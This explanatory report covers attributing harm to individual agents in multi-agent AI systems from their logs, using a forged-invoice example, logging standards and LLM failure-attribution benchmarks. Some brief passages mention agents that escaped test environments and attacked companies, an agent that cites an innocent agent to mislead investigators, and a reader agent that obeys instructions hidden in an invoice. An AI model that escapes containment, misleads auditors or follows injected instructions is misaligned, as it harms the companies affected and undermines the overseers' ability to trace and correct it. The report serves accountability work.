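# Tracing Harmful Outcomes to Individual Agents from the Logs of Multi-Agent Systems

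## What it means to trace a harmful outcome to agents

A multi-agent system is a group of participants that act separately but work on a common task and depend on one another's output. Many such systems consist of large language models, each with its own instructions, tools and role. For example, one plans, others carry out parts of the plan, and another checks the result. Developers divide the work because a single agent handles long and varied jobs badly. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) attribute this to conflicts over how to instruct the agent, what to keep in its limited working context and which goals to give it. But when the work is divided, one agent's invented fact or wrong tool call becomes the next agent's input, and a mistake can pass through several agents before anything visibly goes wrong. Someone then has to work out which agents caused the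 harm, often from the logs alone.

An agent here is any participant whose actions appear separately in the logs. It may be a language model assigned a role, a learned control policy, a robot controller or a human supervisor who presses "approve".

A log, or trace, is the record of one run. Qi and colleagues write it as a sequence of pairs, (i₁, u₁), (i₂, u₂) and so on, where iₜ is the agent active at step t and uₜ is what that agent did. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failed runs, also assumes that one agent acts at each step and that the system picks the agent based on the history so far. Fleets of robots do not take turns this strictly, and *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), an auditing system for machines commanded by language models, allows messages to arrive at any time. In an office system, the log entries are mostly the items that *Auditable Agents* (Nian,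 Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists as worth auditing: tool calls, outside requests, file operations, database queries, approvals, and handovers of tasks between agents.

A harmful outcome is a stated condition that is true in the run under investigation. The condition can be almost anything an investigator can check against the recorded state of the world, so Du and Chen can use one procedure for both an injured worker and a ruined production batch. Given the log and the condition, the task is to rank the agents by their responsibility for the outcome.

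Most research on language-model agents has taken on the narrower task of naming one agent and one step. The step is usually the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. *BLADE* (2026), a diagnostic method, takes this definition from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs, and specifies that the steps before the error stay the same while later steps adjust to the correction. *CoLFA* (2026) has a language model choose one decisive step and then treats the agent that took it as responsible. Unlike this format, a ranking can assign equal responsibility to two agents, and none to an agent that was present throughout.

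### A false invoice

Suppose a company uses four agents to handle invoices from suppliers. The reader examines each invoice and marks it as genuine or suspect. Two approvers, A and B, review the invoices marked genuine, and each decides without seeing the other's decision. The clerk files a copy. At the end of the day, the payment software pays every invoice that the reader marked genuine and at least one approver approved.

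One day a forged invoice comes in. The reader passes it as genuine, both approvers approve it, the clerk files a copy, and that evening the company pays a fraudster. The payment rule is:

payment = reader passes the invoice AND (approver A approves OR approver B approves)

An investigator who knows the rule can ask what would have happened had things gone differently.

| What changes | Does the money go out? |
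|---|---|
| The reader marks the invoice as suspect | No |
| Only approver A refuses | Yes |
| Only approver B refuses | Yes |
| Both approvers refuse | No |
| The clerk files nothing | Yes |

The natural test for a cause is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the action. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. The reader counts as a cause under this test, because the company would have kept its money if the reader had not passed the invoice. Approver A does not, because B's approval would have released the payment anyway, and B does not, because A's approval would have done the same. Both claims about the approvals are true, but together they suggest that the approvals had nothing to do with the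 payment, which is absurd, since no invoice is paid without an approval.

So the question of who caused the harm has no single answer here. Naming only the reader ignores that it cannot release money. Naming A but not B is arbitrary, because they acted identically. Naming everyone in the log would wrongly include the clerk.

Courts have long rejected the approvers' excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two culpable parties each did enough to produce a harm, the law holds both liable even though neither was necessary. Once the reader had passed the invoice, either approval was enough. If the software had paid on the first approval, the second would have come too late to have any effect, and the law does not hold someone liable for a harm when another act pre-empted their own sufficient act. But payments ran at the end of the day, after both approvals, so neither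 pre-empted the other and A and B are in the same position.

Shared causes of this general kind also occur in experiments with multi-agent systems. Du and Chen built a team of language models that solved school mathematics problems (a planner, three solvers, an aggregator to combine the solvers' answers, and a verifier) and planted faults in it. Of the 145 harmful incidents in their three sets of runs, 138 had a solver and the aggregator as joint causes. The design explains much of this figure, since Du and Chen had given the aggregator a duty that, if carried out, would have stopped most bad answers. But companies also install approvers, reviewers and verifiers to stop bad results, and Qi and colleagues find that most attribution methods still assume one cause and one effect.

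### Four questions in one

Tracing a harmful outcome to an agent is difficult partly because the word "responsible" covers at least four questions: whether the agent's action contributed to the outcome, how much it contributed, whether the agent was at fault, and who is legally liable.

An agent is either involved in an outcome or not. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) deliberately set a low threshold for involvement, requiring only that an actor was a cause, even if not the only or most important one. They suggest a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary member of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The reader's pass and A's approval are enough together, but neither is enough alone. The same is true of the reader's pass and B's approval. No such set needs the clerk's copy. On this test the reader, A and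 B are involved and the clerk is not, which fits most people's judgement better than the result of the but-for test.

An agent can also be involved by doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of a plant that dies because its owner failed to water it, and adds that some philosophers deny that absences can be causes. Investigators of agent systems can hardly take that view, because a supervisor who never issued a required halt may be the most important party in the case. The log, however, has no entry for the missing order.

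Even a yes-or-no answer depends on how the investigator models the system. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that two people can agree on the definition of a cause and still disagree about a case because they model it differently. An investigator who wrongly believed that the company required both approvals would conclude that each approver was necessary. Halpern considers this an advantage of a formal definition, since it moves the argument to the facts of how the system works.

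An agent's contribution to a harm is a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the example of an election, where someone who voted for the winner bears less responsibility for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. The more other changes it would take to make an agent's action decisive, the lower its degree of responsibility. These degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total, so several agents can each have a high degree for the same harm. Other scores, such as the Shapley value, divide a total among the agents. An agent's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the agents could join. In the invoice case, any sensible score would presumably rate the two approvers equally and the reader higher, because the approvers served as backups for each other and the reader had no backup. The scores differ in how much higher they rate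 the reader.

Fault also depends on what the agent knew and what it was supposed to do. Halpern describes a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The doctor may bear full causal responsibility for the death, but perhaps no blame if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Halpern notes that legal responsibility may depend more on what the doctor should have known. Suppose that the forged invoice was flawless, that the reader ran every check in its instructions, and that B approved without opening the file, against its instructions. The reader is then the most heavily involved agent but did nothing wrong. B is at fault, although the money would have gone out without B. Du and Chen distinguish involvement from culpability, and hold an agent culpable only if it both contributed to the outcome and broke a duty. A clerk that misfiled the copy would have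 broken a duty but would not be culpable, because the misfiling did not contribute to the loss.

A single responsibility label doesn't show the reasons behind it. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), annotators read short social scenarios and rate one character's responsibility for the bad outcome as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". They must weigh the character's contribution, alternatives, knowledge or control, and role or duty in one judgement. A "low" rating can therefore mean that the character had only a weak link to the outcome or that there were strong mitigating factors, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

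Legal liability has to fall on people or institutions, because AI systems are not legal persons anywhere, as Porter and colleagues observe. The liable party might be the company that ran the four agents or the vendor that supplied the reader. In Porter and colleagues' account, causation is necessary for liability but not sufficient. A negligence claim, for example, also requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm of a kind the duty covers.

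Skipping these steps is dangerous when one of the agents is human. If approver B were an employee, B would be the last person in the chain and the easiest to sue. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The negligent safety driver alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures upstream. Du and Chen therefore offer their findings as an input to insurers, regulators and courts, and decline to apportion legal liability.

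### One event, and what came after it

"The drought caused the famine" and "drowsy driving causes crashes" are both causal claims, but only the first is about a particular event. Philosophers call the first kind token or actual causation and the second type or general causation. An investigator of the forged invoice is looking for token causation. The reader may have caused this loss even if its record is excellent, and approver B may have had no part in a bad payment on some other day even if it approves everything it sees. Statistics about an agent's habits can help an investigator decide where to look first, but they cannot establish how the agent affected this outcome.

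The distinction is easy to miss because some methods called blame attribution score agents' habits. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) takes the gap between the best result a team could expect and the result it can expect given how its members actually behave, and divides that gap among the members. Each member is therefore blamed for expected performance across many possible runs. In the invoice office, this method would measure how much money each agent's way of working tends to lose.

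Blame is also confused with credit assignment, which is part of training. When several agents learn together from one shared reward, the designer has to divide that reward so that each agent's share reflects whether its own actions helped. This uses much of the same mathematics as blame, but Triantafyllou and colleagues separate the two by purpose. Training credit exists to make learning easier, whereas a blame score evaluates contributions and should do so fairly and in a form that people can interpret. A noisy training signal can still work if its errors average out over a million games, but a blame score applies to a single outcome, so its errors can't average out.

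### Who wants a ranking, and what for

Developers want to know what to repair, and often that is the decisive error. In the invoice case, the decisive error is the reader's decision to pass the forged invoice. Correcting that step alone would have saved the company's money, while correcting either approval alone would not, so improving the reader's forgery detection is useful. The operator, meaning the company that runs the system, worries instead that both approvers it installed as a safeguard failed on the same document. A report that names only the reader would leave that weakness unaddressed.

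Insurers care about what kind of event caused a loss as well as who caused it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and finds that which policy applies to a loss can depend on how the loss is described. A poisoned data source may look like a cyber intrusion or a technology error, and a faked video of an executive may look like crime. The forged invoice could also fall under several policies, depending on whether the reader misjudged an ordinary forgery or obeyed instructions that the fraudster had hidden in the document. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes allocating responsibility across such mixed causes as the central challenge for this market. It argues that underwriters should ask, before any loss, what authority the company has delegated to its agents.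 In this office, that means asking who can release a payment and on whose word.

Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. One open question is who is liable when such an action causes a loss.

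A regulator needs an account that it can check. Nian and colleagues consider an agent that has emailed confidential data to the wrong person, and ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. A bare ranking of agents addresses only the third question, and gives a regulator little reason to believe the answer. The vendor of an accused component, unlike everyone else, wants the investigation to give its component a score of zero that it can defend. The clerk's supplier should get one, but the reader's supplier will not, even if the reader did nothing wrong, so it will want the report to show involvement separately from fault.

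## What to log and how to build the graph

An investigator can connect one agent's action to another's only if the log records how they are linked. Developers usually write logs for debugging, which often requires knowing only that a step ran and whether it failed. Nian and colleagues observe that traces show the action taken at each step but leave out which earlier information the action depended on. The investigator therefore has to infer the dependencies. A causal graph represents these dependencies. Its nodes are logged events, and an arrow from one event to another means that the first influenced the second.

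### What the log must contain

To illustrate the necessary information, suppose the reader in the invoice office also has an instruction to refer any invoice with a new bank account to a human.

| What the log needs | In the invoice office | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The author of each entry | "Approver B", not "approval service" | The two approvers look like one agent |
| Order | B approved before the evening payment run | An approval that came too late looks like a cause |
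| What the agent had seen | The invoice and the reader's mark, but not A's decision | B may seem to have copied A |
| What the agent passed on | "Approved", with the invoice number | Nobody can match the approval to the invoice |
| The effect on the world | The bank transferred the money at 18:00 | An order to pay looks like a payment |
| Who delegated the task | The accounts manager gave the reader its instructions | Blame stops at the agent that acted |
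| Required actions never taken | The reader did not refer the invoice to a human | The omission leaves no trace |

It is hard to log what an agent has seen. A system can deliver a file to approver B without B opening it. If the log contains only the delivery, B's approval looks like a judgement about the invoice, when B was relying on the reader's mark. The log needs a separate entry for the tool call that opens the file.

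A log entry can also hold too little. In one example from Nian and colleagues, the log records an agent's call to a database but not the query or the data returned. They measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of necessary fields that each entry holds, because a log can include every action but hardly any of the fields. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log format lacks, no number of entries can settle whether the agents obeyed it. For example, a log with no field for approvals can't show whether a payment was approved.

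Failed attempts belong in the log too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queried customer records and then emailed confidential data. Suppose a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email and a human had approved the second attempt. If the log showed only the query and the sent email, an auditor couldn't tell whether the email was normal or an attempt to get around the policy.

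Required actions that never happened are the hardest case, because an agent that does nothing produces no log entry. The investigator has to get the list of required actions from another source, such as the agents' instructions, and compare it with the log. Du and Chen give each missing required action its own variable in their causal model, so a supervisor's failure to order a halt can count as a cause, just as a message can. But a missing entry may also mean that the action happened and wasn't logged. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of a run might distinguish these cases, but they treat the problem as open.

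### Broken delegation chains

Agents often act because another agent told them to. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, B invokes a third-party skill (a packaged set of instructions and tools), and the skill calls an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the skill was chosen during the run. An investigator who reads this log will blame B, although the fault may lie in what A asked for or in the skill.

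Two measures describe how much of such chains a log preserves. For each relevant action, the true chain runs from the agent that carried it out back to the person or agent that originally wanted it. Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose whole chain the investigator can recover:

attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions

Attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered per action, counting from the agent that acted:

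attribution chain depth = total links recovered / all relevant actions

Suppose a log covers four actions. Three have chains of two members, both preserved in the log. The fourth has a chain of three, but the log preserves only the agent that acted. Completeness is 3/4, and depth is (2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.75. Depth means little without completeness, because even a perfect log has a depth of only 2 when agents act directly for a user and never delegate. The depth count also stops at the first gap, so if the log names the user who started the job but not the agent in between, the user adds nothing.

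Even software built for auditing can fail to record these chains in full. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a tool that checks and logs each tool call before it runs. They report that it added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds per call, so delay is hardly an obstacle. But it recorded only the agent that made the call and the session it belonged to, not the full chain of delegation behind them.

Their method for runs whose logs have disappeared has a similar gap, since it recovers the authors and order of passages in the final text but not which agents had communicated with each other. It hides statistical signals in each agent's wording so that an auditor can later work out who wrote which passage. With four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens (the word fragments language models produce) correctly, although agent-level attribution was only about 22–24% in a test that stripped out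 every agent identifier.

A delegation chain is also only part of a causal graph. Approver A delegated nothing to approver B, and the reader delegated nothing to either, but all three contributed to the payment. For outcomes with joint causes, Nian and colleagues propose recovering a subgraph instead of a chain, with an arrow wherever one component's output influenced another's action.

### What the law and the draft standards require

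The European Union's AI Act will require logs, but not in this detail. *Article 12*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, providers must work out what to record from the system's purpose and risks, according to the AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to activemind.legal's text of *Article 19*.

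These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some of the technical literature is wrong or out of date on this point, including Du and Chen, who describe the logging obligation as already in force.

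The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the same regulation moved machinery, including factory robots, out of the Act's full high-risk regime, and that the European Commission must instead write the equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. The invoice office would probably have no duty under Article 12, since paying suppliers is not among the listed high-risk uses.

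Even years of logs may not give an investigator enough information to draw an arrow in the graph. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy the article for high-risk work shared by humans and AI. Such logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

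Formal standards might fill in the detail, but as of June neither the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, nor its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was finished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that month that the first had reached its final draft and the second had gone out for comment.

Individuals writing for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, have made more specific proposals for agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The request passed through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and without linked records the user can't tell which was at fault. The draft proposes four kinds of record: conversations and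 approvals, actions, delegations, and changes in an agent's permissions. A conversation record can also note that an agent should have referred a decision to a human but didn't. Outside services separately record the requests they receive, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

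*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single format in which every record gives the agent, its software version, the session, the type of action and the outcome. Each record also states whether it was written before or after the action. In high-risk systems, any action that moves money needs a record beforehand, showing that someone or something authorised it, and another afterwards.

Both drafts give each record a "parent", but the word means something different in each. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's example of an agent that creates a calendar event, the parent is the user interaction that motivated the action, so an investigator can reasonably turn it into an arrow. In Sharif's format, the parent is the previous record in the session. If the invoice office logged its whole day as one session, the parent links would form a single line from the reader through A, B and the clerk to the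 payment. Turning those links into arrows would imply that the clerk was a cause of the loss and that A influenced B.

Sharif's format also bans raw inputs and outputs, for privacy, and stores hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. Matching hashes can show that the approver received exactly what the reader sent. If the software adds one line to the text on the way, the hashes no longer match, and nobody can tell from them what either agent wrote. An operator that wants to investigate incidents therefore has to store the text separately.

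### Where the arrows come from

The agent that acted is the most direct source of an arrow. In Du and Chen's system, each message contains its author, its content, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, the effect the author commits to, and a signature. Each message cited in the list becomes an arrow. Du and Chen treat a citation as the author's admission that it acted because of the earlier message. If an agent cites a message that is not in the log, the investigator at least knows that something is missing.

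A language model's citations may not match what shaped its answer. If B leaves out the reader's mark, the graph shows B deciding independently and omits one of the reader's links to the payment. If B cites everything it has received, the graph includes agents that had no real influence. A hostile agent can also cite an innocent one on purpose.

Arrows can also come from the software's conventions, since a tool's result answers a request and an agent's work carries out a delegation. Call identifiers in the logs make these links easy to draw, and Sharif requires every tool response to name the call it answers. Without identifiers, the investigator needs a rule for matching results to requests and work to delegations. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer such rules from the format of the messages and an ordinary program to apply them.

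A bad rule for matching requests to results can reverse the findings. Suppose the reader checks the bank account for a genuine invoice, then the one for a forged invoice. The answer for the forgery, "account unknown", comes back first, followed by "account matches" for the genuine invoice. A rule that pairs the first request with the first answer swaps them, so the forged invoice seems to have passed its check and the reader, which ignored a warning, appears to have done its job. If the graph has no arrow from a request to its result, the result appears to have no cause, and the investigation misses whoever requested it.

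Protocol links show that information arrived, but not whether the agent used it. Deng and colleagues use a language model to find places in the log where one step uses another's content, such as a calculation that takes its figures from an earlier search. These semantic links are the easiest to get wrong. For example, both approvers might write that "the account matches our supplier list" because both took the phrase from the reader, and a model comparing the two texts could mistakenly infer that B had followed A. The investigator might then suppose that B would have refused if A had, and wrongly treat A as necessary for the payment. The investigator can rule out this link if the log shows that B never saw A's decision.

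Missing semantic links are harder to catch. If B skipped its own checks because the reader had marked the invoice as genuine, B's approval may never mention the mark. In that case, a language model can't find the link in the text, and the graph omits the reader's influence on B.

### Statistical tests and credit weights

Some systems produce numbers instead of messages. A fleet of delivery robots, for example, logs speeds and positions many times a minute. An investigator can look for influence in these logs with the Granger test, which checks whether one series can be predicted better from its own past and another series' past together than from its own past alone.

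To test whether robot X influences robot Y, the investigator fits two models of Y's speed, using the last h time steps:

without X: yₜ = a₀ + a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + aₕyₜ₋ₕ + error

with X: yₜ = a₀ + a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + aₕyₜ₋ₕ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + … + bₕxₜ₋ₕ + error

The coefficients are fitted afresh in each model. If E₁ is the sum of squared errors without X, E₂ the sum with X, and T the number of time points used, the test statistic is:

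F = [(E₁ − E₂) / h] / [E₂ / (T − 2h − 1)]

Suppose h is 2, T is 105, and adding X reduces the squared errors from 100 to 80. Then F = (20/2) / (80/100) = 12.5. The usual cut-off at the 5% level is about 3.1, so the investigator draws an arrow from X to Y.

That arrow shows prediction, not necessarily causation. Suppose a dispatcher orders both robots to slow down, and the order reaches X a second before Y. X's speed then predicts Y's well, but stopping X by hand would not affect Y. The correct arrows go from the dispatcher to each robot. Adding the dispatcher's orders to both models may remove the false arrow, but only if the log contains those orders.

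*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) uses repeated Granger tests to build the graph for a live monitoring system, because the system can't run the experiments that would establish causes directly. Testing many pairs of agents creates false arrows by chance. Among 100 agents there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so tests at the 5% level would produce about 495 arrows even if no agent influenced any other.

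The test can also miss real influence. It may miss an effect that occurs within one time step of the log. It also needs variation in an agent's behavior, so a supervisor who never orders a halt will have no arrows in the graph, even if the missing order explains the accident. Because the test needs many observations, it can find general causation, meaning that X tends to affect Y, but it can't be fitted to a single event such as one forged invoice.

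Arrows can also have weights that show how much each agent or event contributed, which turns a causal graph into a credit graph. Alqithami, for instance, computes weights similar to Shapley values. Missing or false arrows make these weights wrong. Suppose the reader has a weight of 0.6 for the payment, and approvers A and B have 0.2 each. If A's arrow is missing and the investigator rescales the other weights to add up to one, the reader's weight rises to 0.75 and B's to 0.25, so both take on blame that belongs to A. A false arrow takes weight from the real causes and gives it to an agent that had no part in the outcome.

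Cut-offs cause a different problem. An investigator who ignores any weight below 0.1 would exclude ten agents with a weight of 0.08 each, even though together they account for most of the outcome.

### The backward slice

Once the graph exists, the investigator can discard most of a long log and keep only the events that have some path to the harmful outcome. These events are called the backward slice. To find them, the investigator starts at the outcome, adds every event with an arrow into it, then every event with an arrow into those, and continues until there are no new events to add. Programmers use the same technique to find which lines of code could have affected a wrong value.

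In Du and Chen's version, the slice contains every verified message with a chain of citations leading to the harmful event. It also includes the duties in force at the time, since an action that nobody took has no message to cite. In the invoice office, the reader never made the referral to a human, so the investigator would add the missing referral as an event with an arrow to the payment.

An agent can be in the slice without being a cause. For example, an adviser is still in it if everyone read and rejected its advice. The slice only limits the list of suspects, and sometimes only slightly. In many systems, all the agents read the same conversation. If every entry has an arrow to every later one, the slice from the last entry is the whole log. Drawing arrows only where an agent used what it read narrows the slice, but brings back the risk of missing an arrow that belongs in the graph.

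A missing arrow usually does more damage than a false one. If a false arrow brings the clerk into the slice, investigators can later clear the clerk by re-running the day without the filing and finding that the money still goes out. But if a missing arrow leaves an agent out of the slice, they never test that agent. So when investigators are unsure about an arrow, they should generally keep it while they look for suspects and mark it as doubtful.

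### The invoice graph, with and without one arrow

The log of the forged invoice gives six events. The arrows follow from what each agent had seen and from the payment rule.

| Event | Arrows in from |
|---|---|
| 1. The forged invoice arrives | None |
| 2. The reader marks it as genuine | 1 |
| 3. Approver A approves it | 1, 2 |
| 4. Approver B approves it | 1, 2 |
| 5. The clerk files a copy | 1, 2 |
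| 6. The software pays the fraudster | 2, 3, 4 |

The slice starts at event 6 and adds events 2, 3 and 4. The arrows into those events come from events 1 and 2, so adding event 1 completes the slice. Event 5 stays out because no arrow leads from the filed copy to any other event. The clerk saw the same invoice as everyone else and acted before the payment, but its action has no path to the loss.

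The investigator has to attach the payment rule to event 6, because the arrows alone don't show how the approvals combine. The graph would look the same if the company required both.

Now suppose the payment software has a single "approved by" field, and B's approval overwrites A's. An investigator who relies on that field will draw an arrow to the payment from B but not from A, even though A's approval is still recorded elsewhere in the log and every remaining entry is true.

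| | Correct graph | Arrow from A missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the slice | Reader, A and B | Reader and B |
| Apparent payment rule | Reader passes AND (A approves OR B approves) | Reader passes AND B approves |
| If only B had refused | The money still goes out | The money appears to stay |
| Approver A | Contributed as much as B | Cleared, like the clerk |

Because one arrow is missing, A no longer looks responsible and B looks as necessary as the reader. B's vendor could now face a false claim that B alone could have stopped the payment.

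Missing the arrow from the reader to the payment would matter less, because the reader would remain in the slice through its arrows to A and B. It would also still look necessary, because the approvers only review invoices that the reader has marked as genuine. A has no other path to the payment, so the investigator can recover its missing arrow only by comparing the graph with the company's payment rule, which mentions two approvers.

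## Finding suspects by reading the log

The easiest way to find suspects is to give the log to a language model and have it name an agent and a step. This doesn't require rerunning the system or even having access to it. The model acts as a judge: it reads what happened and estimates what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Its only evidence is the log, which may include text that an agent wrote to mislead it. Most research on such judges comes from debugging, so the harmful outcome studied is usually a wrong answer to a question.

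### The decisive error in Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task the form that most later work has kept, and built the Who&When benchmark to test it. They put the decisive error in symbols. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, agent i's mistake at step t is decisive if Δ(i, t) = 1:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at step t) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

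If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one is the answer, and whoever made it is the responsible agent.

This is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues have the later actions change after the correction "to ensure correctness", which could mean that later agents react to the correction as they normally would, or that they make no further mistakes. The difference matters when two agents fail in parallel. Suppose the forged invoice looked flawless, so the reader did nothing wrong, but both approvers skipped a phone call to the supplier that would have exposed it. A approved a few minutes before B. If B behaves normally after A's correction, B still approves and the money still goes out. Correcting B doesn't stop the payment either, so the run has no decisive error. If B makes no mistakes after A's correction, the money doesn't go out, and A is the only agent held responsible because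 it acted first.

The benchmark has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these, each for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team with agents for tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Its logs have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling the failures. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes revisit websites to check whether the information had been available. Each was unsure of 15–30% of their own annotations, and the three discussed those cases until they agreed.

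### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures. In the all-at-once procedure, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

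The table shows GPT-4o's results, averaged over the two kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Procedure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two main figures from this work, 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step, therefore come from different procedures. Reading the whole log at once helps the judge identify the agent, because it can compare how all the agents behaved, but this method did worse than chance at identifying the exact step. Reading step by step is more precise, but the judge can stop too early, at a mistake that was later repaired.

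Zhang and colleagues combined the two procedures on the Magentic-One logs. They used the all-at-once judge to pick the agent, then searched only that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but used almost nine times as much text as the all-at-once procedure alone.

The judges did better across many cases than on single ones. All three procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error in Magentic-One. This result is more useful to a developer than to an investigator tracing a single forged invoice.

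### Newer models

Newer models have surpassed these accuracies. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models on the same benchmark with plain prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the logs from automatically assembled systems. On the harder Magentic-One logs, Opus 4.8 found the step in 39.3% and Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1%. The percentages imply that this second test had only 28 logs, so each log changes a score by 3.6 points. Even so, 39.3% is far above 8.8%, the best step accuracy on Magentic-One in the original main comparison.

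Small models still do badly at finding the failing step, though perhaps not because they lack the information. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the step from a model's internal activations. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, while a classifier using its activations found it in 47.6%. They conclude that the activations contain information that is missing from the model's answers. But the classifier was trained on labelled logs, so it may also have learned what failing steps in this benchmark tend to look like. Strengthening the link between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that produce the answer raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%.

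### Following the error through the graph

DeFA, a system by Deng and colleagues, gives the judge both the log and the dependency graph of protocol and semantic links between steps. It starts from the graph and narrows it down to one verdict.

DeFA divides a long log into segments. The model reads each segment in full, along with summaries of the others, so it can check whether an agent later used or corrected a piece of information. It goes through every step and lists those that may have contributed to the failure, such as one where an agent makes a claim that conflicts with the task or skips a necessary check.

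DeFA then traces each candidate backwards to look for the source of the bad information, and forwards to look for later steps that repeated the error, made it worse or corrected it. The resulting propagation graph can include steps that the first search missed.

To reach a verdict, the model compares the steps in the propagation graph. It checks whether the agent could have acted correctly at each step and whether the run would then have succeeded. If several steps pass both tests, it picks the one that explains the failure most directly and has the best evidence. This differs slightly from the benchmark's rule, which is to pick the earliest.

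In one run from Who&When, a team had to count the films that two top-ten lists shared. The web-browsing agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, the assistant compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave five as the answer instead of six. The propagation graph linked the three steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The table from step 12 had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant had put the eleventh film in the top ten instead. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the human annotators had. Without checking step 16 against step 12, the web-browsing agent would have been a plausible suspect.

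Using GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%. The best of seven other methods reached 63.6% and 43.5% with the same model. Deng and colleagues then removed parts of DeFA to see what each contributed.

| Version of DeFA | Labelled step reached the verdict | Right step | Right agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.2% | 52.7% | 72.3% |
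| Log left in one piece | 75.0% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| No dependency graph | 77.7% | 42.4% | 58.2% |
| No propagation graph | 78.8% | 40.8% | 56.5% |
| Neither graph | 73.4% | 36.4% | 53.8% |
| Arrows hidden at the verdict only | 83.2% | 40.2% | 57.1% |

In the last row, the model chose among the same steps, with the same text, but without information on how the error had spread between them. Step accuracy fell by 12.5 points, to about what it was with no propagation graph. So the graph shortens the list of suspects and also helps the model tell the source of an error from its effects.

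The first column shows that narrowing the list removed the labelled step in about one failure in six, so the final judge could not choose it. Long logs are also still a problem. DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time on the Who&When logs of 33 to 130 steps. Some logs no longer fit into a model's working context, so *SAFARI*, a system presented in 2026, gives the judge tools to search the log and read parts of it.

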